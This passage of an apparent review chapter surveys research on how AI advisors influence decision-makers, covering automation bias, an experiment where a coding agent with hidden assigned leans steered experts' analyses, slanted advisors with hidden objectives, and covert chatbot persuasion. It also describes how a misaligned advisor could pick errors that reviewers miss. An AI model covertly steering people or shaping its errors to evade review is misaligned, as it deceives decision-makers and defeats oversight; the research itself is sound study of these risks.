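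Even in simple settings, people don't behave as the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to share it with another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. Ministers seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out about a study that nobody showed them.

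Experiments with deliberately slanted AI advisors suggest that their users don't notice much either. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had 233 people rate their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), these advisors raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants called the two slanted versions helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*, a German news report, describes an experiment in Bayreuth with 3,700 people in which an AI could also lead investors to choose the worse of the funds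 on offer. In both experiments one option was better, so a well-informed person could have recognized the bad advice, whereas selective framing matters most where no option is clearly wrong.

### How much room an honest analysis leaves

Analysis also requires choices about what to measure, which cases to include and which statistical method to use, and two competent people can choose differently. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents different personas (descriptions of the kind of researcher to imitate) and asked them the same question about the same data. In four high-stakes fields, the agents reported different and often opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. When 42 human teams analysed one immigration dataset, their estimates also differed along ideological lines, and the AI agents reproduced 72% of that gap.

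An agent may not need a persona to slant an analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured agents' beliefs about several topics, then gave them identical numbers presented as evidence about different subjects. In all three fields it covered, agents were most likely to reach a positive conclusion when the presentation matched their prior beliefs and least likely when it went against them. The logs showed that some agents also worked through the data differently. Part of this could be sound reasoning, since a Bayesian should demand more evidence for a surprising claim. The paper calls its evidence for motivated reasoning only suggestive.

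The findings do not all agree. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) told two coding agents that immigration reduces support for social policy, a belief that shifts the estimates of human researchers who hold it. The agents' average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents changed some analytical decisions, but not in the pattern that human researchers with that belief follow. So an opinion in an agent's instructions does not reliably affect its results, and the effect may depend on whether the agent is asked to play a character or merely reads a statement. None of these experiments paired the agent with a human analyst who could have corrected its bias.

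### The Anthropic trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested whether experts correct an agent's lean. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the results in October 2026. Its *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption behind such work, that the agent writes code, does the calculations and offers advice, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

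Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, took part in the trial. Each acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. Its board was deciding whether to offer the service to all farms or end it, and had set a threshold of roughly a 3–4% gain in productivity. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

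Five decisions along the way had two defensible answers each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms |
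| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it to all farms |

These are ordinary professional disagreements. Levels adjustment compares farms with and without the service after correcting for known differences between them, while difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. Weighting by production makes the estimate depend mostly on the largest farms. Enrolled farms volunteered for the service, so it may have helped them more than it would help other members.

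For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that none of the participants guessed that anyone had assigned the agent its position.

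On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin determined which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been 50% if the agent had had no influence, and the participants' own views cannot explain the difference. An agent's lean towards an option raised the probability that the participant chose it by 72 percentage points, from about 14% to about 86%.

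Some of this agreement may have been reasonable. If an analyst sees little difference between two methods, accepting the agent's suggestion saves time and loses nothing. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which fits that explanation. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were convinced or merely went along. But indifference does not easily explain why participants who had already taken a position switched to the agent's side 60% of the time when it disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than participants whose agent agreed with them. There were probably few such cases, because on 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the participant took a position.

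*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (ITHome, 2026) reports that research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. All the participants knew the statistical methods, but they were new to farming, and slightly under a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. A specialist in agricultural economics might have had firmer views on yield per hectare. But ministers and board members usually know less about the methods than these participants did.

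*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often slowed down to break up the task and examine the agent's output. This seems at first to contradict the earlier result, but the two findings are compatible if expertise helps people recognise invalid work without giving them much reason to resist a valid option that somebody else prefers.

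### How the small choices settled the large one

The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a much weaker effect than its preferences about the analysis. An agent that favoured extending the service made that recommendation 17 percentage points more likely, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). On its own, this result suggests that the experts kept control of the decision that mattered to the board.

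The earlier choices undermine that reading. In an exploratory analysis, which way the agents leaned on the four analytical decisions was enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, or for about ten fewer of the 50 participants.

The board's threshold helps explain how this could happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the middle estimate of the service's benefit is 3.5% and each of the four choices moves it up or down by half a percentage point. An agent that wins all four arguments in one direction raises the estimate to 5.5%, and an agent that wins them all in the other direction lowers it to 1.5%. An analyst will recommend extending the service if her estimate is 5.5% and ending it if her estimate is 1.5%. The agent has little left to influence by then, because her own estimate already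 supports the recommendation.

The trial measured whether participants followed the agent's final lean against their own numbers, which would have been a more obvious failure. The lean made such a mismatch 23 percentage points more likely, but this result was not significant either (p = 0.110). Participants mostly seem to have drawn sensible conclusions from an analysis that the agent had largely chosen.

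The 82% figure is less secure than the 86% because it comes from an analysis outside the registered plan. It also rests on few participants per combination, since four leans, each with two possible directions, make 16 combinations, with about three participants for each. The researchers filed their plan publicly only after the first 17 participants had started. Filing a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing a method after seeing which one gives the result they want, so late filing weakens that protection. This casts little doubt on a 72-point effect with random assignment, but it matters more for borderline results such as the 17-point one.

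The trial also used only one task with synthetic data, and both options on every decision were defensible by design. It therefore shows that an agent can determine which reasonable analysis an expert produces, but not that it can get an expert to accept a bad one. This limits the harm, because if all 16 reasonable analyses of a programme come out in its favour, an advisor trying to stop it has to push for an unreasonable one, and a reviewer then has an error to find. Steering of this kind has the most effect on close decisions, though many decisions reach a minister because they are close.

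### Leans that nobody assigned

Anthropic's researchers told the agent which side to take, but an ordinary agent has no such instruction, so they also ran the task with an uninstructed agent. It chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to Cornelißen. Ordinary users of this model would therefore probably see it favor the same options repeatedly, though this consistency doesn't show that the options are bad or that the model would argue for them as persistently as the instructed agents did.

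The coin flips in the trial spread the agents' influence evenly over both options. Outside the trial, a shared default would push every user in the same direction. If ten research teams each made the same two-way analytical choice independently, with even odds, at least nine would agree about 2% of the time. If all ten used agents with the same lean and followed it 86% of the time, at least nine would agree about 58% of the time. A minister who read all ten reports would take their agreement as strong confirmation, though much of it would come from one model. ITHome reports that the researchers warn of this false consensus and think it could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

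Human analysts have leanings too, as the 42 immigration teams showed, so replacing an agent with a person does not make an analysis neutral. But human leanings have the advantage of varying from person to person. A ministry that commissions work from several people with different views has some chance of seeing where they disagree, and readers of that work may know the analysts' reputations. Using the same model for all the work removes this variety unless someone deliberately restores it, for instance by having the agent argue both sides.

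### Why a review for errors misses the steering

Having another expert check the analysis for mistakes before it reaches the decision-maker cannot reveal the lean. Reviewers normally look for faulty code, bad arithmetic, or a method that does not suit the data. The Greenfields task had 16 combinations of defensible analytical choices, and any of them would pass such a review if executed well. The lean affects which of the 16 the reviewer receives. Turner makes a similar point about analysts, whose work can look sound while depending heavily on judgement calls they barely considered.

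*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) tested something close to this safeguard. AI analysts examined a fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets, and an AI auditor screened every run for valid methods. The analyses still varied widely, often reaching opposite conclusions about the hypothesis. Even after the screening, changing the analyst's persona or the underlying model could steer the results.

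A reviewer would also learn little by checking whether the choices in one report all favour the same conclusion. If an unbiased analyst made four such choices at random, all four would do so one time in eight, which is too often to justify an accusation. A pattern would show up over dozens of reports, but only if the office recorded which way each choice moved the estimate, which requires rerunning the analysis with the alternatives. A second agent built on the same model is a poor substitute for this work because it may well accept the same defaults.

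The agent's competence makes its lean harder to notice. ITHome reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips assigned only the agents' leans, so they can't establish how much of this improvement the agent caused. Still, an office that banned the agent to avoid its lean might get slower analysis with many more mistakes. If it kept the agent, its reviewers would find fewer errors and have less reason to question the work.

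Asking the analysts would not help much either. After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An analyst who finds an argument convincing can sincerely give it as her reason without mentioning the agent, because where she first heard it may seem irrelevant.

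A minister or board member who receives such a report sees a qualified expert's signature, a sound method and reasons given in the expert's name. She can allow for an AI's preferences only if she knows that an AI took part and which choices it influenced. Otherwise, she will trust those preferences as much as she trusts the expert.

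## Accepting or overriding a recommendation

The analysts in the Greenfields trial were unlikely to make a bad choice by following their agent, because both options were always defensible. Other advice is either right or wrong, and the power to refuse it protects a decision-maker only if she can tell which. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure both, describes the ideal as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. One common explanation for overreliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

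### Why the acceptance rate proves little

Suppose an AI advisor makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. A careful reviewer accepts those 90 and rejects the other 10. A careless one accepts all 10 wrong recommendations and 80 of the right ones, and rejects the remaining 10. Both accept 90%, but the careful reviewer makes no mistakes and the careless one makes 20.

Researchers can tell such people apart only if they know which advice was right. In an experiment that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes, the AI was right in 75% of trials, and the participants' responses divided like this:

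| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted it | 54.2% of trials | 15.3% (overreliance) |
| Person overrode it | 20.8% (underreliance) | 9.7% |

About two thirds of the overrides rejected correct advice, yet participants also accepted most of the wrong advice. They were right in no more than 63.9% of trials, even assuming that every override of wrong advice led to the right answer. Accepting all the advice would have made them right in 75%. A richer display of the AI's advice raised acceptance of correct advice from 67.8% to 77.4% and of wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%, so people followed the AI more often without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

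A person who agrees with an AI's recommendation may already have held the same view. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only when the person's initial decision differed from the AI's. Where nobody had recorded an initial decision, it compares people who saw the advice with people who didn't.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and that 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The product resembles the advisor in Sobel's model, who earns a reputation before using it to deceive.

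A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans twice, once with an AI's markings and once without. Some markings pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. The last two columns below show how often readers rated those scans as clear.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong | Scans rated clear, no AI | Scans rated clear, false AI finding |
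|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both studies, but eliminated it only on the brain scans, where each percentage comes from just 30 readings. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so the drop combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. A warning may not prevent that harm. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable.

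Training in the use of AI did not prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, these errors were clinically significant and about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

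Physicians with the altered suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with unaltered suggestions, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, their scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed suggestions than they would have with none.

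### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces both intuition and deliberate thought. Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants, including people without AI, who solved puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

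In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Because the researchers dictated the answers, it matters little that GPT-4o is an old model. Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

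The second of those percentages overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" the wrong answer would probably have given it anyway. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. It was 45.8% for people working alone, 71.0% on puzzles where the chatbot was right and 31.5% on puzzles where it was wrong, including the puzzles on which participants never consulted it. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and right advice raised it by 25. Participants with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

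People may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and colleagues, reports that access to AI advice nearly eliminated that response in five experiments where the advice was usually wrong. "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Rewards for accuracy made people seek the advice less often and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. A minister can give the equivalent of that answer by sending a paper back for more work instead of approving or refusing it. She will lose this useful option if a fluent recommendation makes her feel that she already knows enough.

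### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Professionals have also caught a machine's errors on the job. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were incorrect.

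The workers did use the tool, investigating more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones after it arrived. But their decisions matched the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed ones. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since more than half of the investigations of cases that had been scored too low led the agency to provide services, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range.

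They were less successful with scores that were too high. When the fault wrongly triggered the supervisor rule, they still investigated 57% of the cases, compared with 66% of all cases where the rule applied. Most of the incorrect scores were close to the correct ones, so this was a mild test.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear what the caller reported and look up the correct history in the county's records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

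### Professionals who discount advice

Ignoring good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from a model that diagnosed the cases much better than they did, though some may have asked it the wrong questions.

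Doctors may take little notice of an AI's assessment in ordinary clinical work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of colleagues who had not received one. The two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is also consistent with the chatbot's assessments mostly matching what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

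Judges have shown similar independence. The review *Man and Machine* (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. The scores may not deserve more weight, so this isn't necessarily underreliance. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a trial that randomised whether a judge received risk-assessment recommendations before deciding on cash bail. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them less accurate.

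Overriding a recommendation can still cause problems. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention.

Partial reliance can also work well. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when choosing which cases to investigate. The support reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. Workers directed more investigations towards the children at greatest risk, but they did not follow the algorithm's predictions mechanically.

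### The savings-bank experiment

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested what happens when a professional has the final say and then passes the advice on. In September 2021, 27 bankers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten personal loans as possible investments, before and after seeing an AI's risk estimate. The AI had predicted defaults with 73% accuracy in earlier tests. The bankers saw only its risk estimate because the researchers wanted them to form their own view on whether to invest. They earned €10 for each correct recommendation out of two picked at random.

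After seeing the AI's estimates, the bankers moved closer to its view, but their final recommendations matched the AI's in only 70% of cases. Their recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

The bankers' involvement did affect customers' decisions. Yang and colleagues gave 130 customers €100 to invest in each of ten loans and told them that the advice came from an AI, a banker, or a banker working with an AI. For the four loans on which the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched it 79% of the time when they believed a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% when they believed it came from the AI alone. An online follow-up experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, but found no evidence that people expected the advice to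 be better.

The customers benefited because most of the advice was good. Yang and colleagues recognise that human involvement would make people more receptive to AI advice "for better or worse". A minister who reads that an official has reviewed an AI's recommendation may likewise give it more weight, even if the review did not make it more accurate.

### What makes people accept or refuse

In the imaging studies, inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead, and Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed fewer wrong answers. But people who know more can also rely on AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and one of the strong teams rejected too much correct advice while one of the weak teams accepted too much wrong advice. Overall, a team's skill at answering did not predict its skill at using the AI.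 The difficulty of checking a particular claim may matter more. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when claims are harder to verify independently, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance. Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, did not reproduce the effect of time pressure. A 30-second limit reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%, but participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit as without it (72% compared with 75%). They may have checked so little even without the limit that a deadline made little difference. Workload should matter more where checking takes real effort. A minister with 40 papers to approve in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If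 a proper check takes two hours, she can check only four papers and must leave the other 36 unread.

People who see an algorithm make mistakes tend to stop following it, even when it remains more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people rely on a system less when it repeats the same mistake, and more when they have some control over its output. A system that makes obvious but harmless mistakes may therefore have less influence than one whose mistakes are rare, serious and hard to see.

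Feedback and rewards can make people more discerning about AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 people used the chatbot, and some of them earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. That group rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still got only 45.5% correct, compared with 64.2% when they worked without AI. A minister, however, may wait years to learn how a decision turned out, and even then the cause may be unclear.

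When overrides are recorded, accepting a recommendation is safer for a child-welfare official's career, whatever she thinks of the advice. If she overrides correct advice and a child is then hurt, the record will count against her, but if she accepts wrong advice, she can say that she followed the system. Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation, which probably pushed workers toward accepting. The share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after the county introduced the tool, though the scores themselves explain some of that increase. Accountability for being right has the opposite effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, and they suggest that this is important for elected or highly visible decision-makers such as judges.

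People may also be less cautious with a system because it only advises. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people which of three AI advisors they would use for various hypothetical tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about consultation, compared with 38% when the AI would act on their behalf. Being less cautious about advice is sensible if people can effectively refuse it. But if they usually accept the advice, consulting the system can have much the same result as letting it act.

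### Random errors and plausible ones

A reviewer is most likely to catch bad advice when she has contradicting information from another source, enough time and skill to notice the conflict, and no reason to fear overriding the advice. The workers in Allegheny County had at least the first two. The physicians in Pakistan scored lower even though they could consult other resources, perhaps because the diagnosis seemed plausible and they saw little reason to look further.

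How often a minister catches an advisor's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose that half of the advisor's possible mistakes conflict with something she already knows, and that she catches 80% of those but only 10% of the others. If mistakes occur at random, she will catch 45% overall. But if the advisor is misaligned, or compromised (altered by someone with access to its data, instructions or weights), and can predict which kind she usually misses, it will make only that kind, and she will catch 10%. If her office tested her with random mistakes, it would measure 45% and badly overestimate her protection against such an advisor.

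The faulty scores in Allegheny County were random in the sense that nobody had chosen them to fool the workers, and the workers' records often showed where the scores were wrong. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that matched most people's first thought, so the chatbot looked more reliable when participants checked it against their own intuition. Participants rejected only about a fifth of the wrong answers. This contrast fits the minister example but doesn't prove it, since trained staff handling real cases differ from volunteers solving puzzles in many other ways. Neither study varied the type of error while keeping everything else the same.

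Other evidence also suggests that people overlook errors that suit them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10% of teams with a correct initial answer abandoned it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences. An advisor that knew a decision-maker's inclinations could choose its errors to match them.

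An error that is easy to miss may still be useless to the advisor, because it must also lead to the outcome the advisor favours. Drastic orders are rarely right, so a recommendation to give one will invite the decision-maker's scrutiny. The advisor has much more freedom on technical questions where the decision-maker has no opinion, no other source of information and little chance of learning later that she was wrong.

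## Persuasion in conversation

A decision-maker who doubts a recommendation can ask the AI advisor to explain it. This is sensible, but it also lets the advisor answer her particular doubts one by one. Researchers who measured how much such conversations persuade people got results that differ by a factor of ten. Most of the difference comes from whether they made sure the conversation took place.

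### AI against champion debaters

As recently as 2025, it was unclear whether chatbots persuaded people better than humans did. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a 5,267-person experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, in which persuasion by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by humans had practically the same effect.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was clearly more persuasive than expert humans. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of people who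 had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. The debaters chose the policies by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople picked at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
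| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. They also won over 48% of the people who initially opposed the proposal, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and none was higher than the AI average.

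In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

When the researchers asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

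### How the AI's lead disappeared

Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap in two ways. First, they let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions questioning it, reading its instructions and looking up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table pools three experiments.) The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance.

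Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

The AI seems to have won by delivering more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without restrictions and about 12 with them. The restrictions lowered participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

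Extra claims seem to bring diminishing returns. The slowed AI made 12 claims and moved people by 9.7 points, about as much as the coached debaters did. Without the slowdown, the AI made 25 more claims but moved people only about 4 points more.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made only about five checkable claims per conversation and were just as persuasive as the slowed AI with its 12, so each of their claims seems to have persuaded people more. The restrictions changed the length and speed of replies together, so it's impossible to say which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may give people less chance to think of objections. The older experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits the general pattern, since its chatbot wrote a median of 281 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the newer systems put into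 one message.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared eight prompting strategies and three kinds of extra training. According to the abstract circulated by Rand, a co-author, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

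A minister would have trouble checking so many claims. If her staff need ten minutes to verify each one, a 15-minute conversation containing twelve claims would take two hours to check, and one containing 37 would take more than six. Insisting on short answers would help, but the experiment suggests that the AI would still have as much influence as a well-prepared champion debater.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

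In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. A chatbot in ordinary use must wait for the topic to come up, or raise it unprompted, as xAI's Grok did in May 2025, and risk detection. *Overt persuasion* means arguing openly for a position in a conversation about it. *Covert persuasion* hides the attempt, for example by slipping arguments into conversations about something else.

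Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared covert and overt AI persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening and at most once per conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single overtly persuasive conversation about basic income.

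Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 would move someone from the middle of the population past 64% of it, and a shift of 0.034 would move them past about 51%. The overt conversation changed support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. The covert campaign changed it by one point, which was indistinguishable from zero.

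The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic partly because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and they expected nearly every user in the group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news and suggested economic topics on its home page, but 40% of the group had still not encountered basic income by the end.

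The covert conversations had a weak effect only partly because many people never heard the assigned argument. Being in the covert group raised the share who heard it at least once by 51 percentage points. If those people had shifted as much as people who had the overt conversation, the covert group's average shift would have been about 0.18, five times what Velez and colleagues found. They estimate that hearing the argument at least once shifted people by only 0.068. One likely reason is that the covert conversations said less about basic income. The sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

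In a side experiment, the chatbot did not have to find an opening to raise the topic, because the researchers paid users to discuss social media with it during the first four weeks. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some users, using instructions modelled on the covert ones, and to be balanced with others. The favourable version moved users' views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

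| What happened to the user | Shift in views (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert chatbot, whether or not the topic arose | 0.034 |
| The same, for users who heard the argument because of it | 0.068 |
| Directed to discuss a topic on which the chatbot had a slant | 0.168 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 |

The third row concerns a different topic, so the comparison is rough. But it is the closest of the four to a minister asking for advice, because the user raises the subject and the chatbot already leans one way. Velez and colleagues regard this test as similar to the overt one.

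### Whether noticing the persuasion helps

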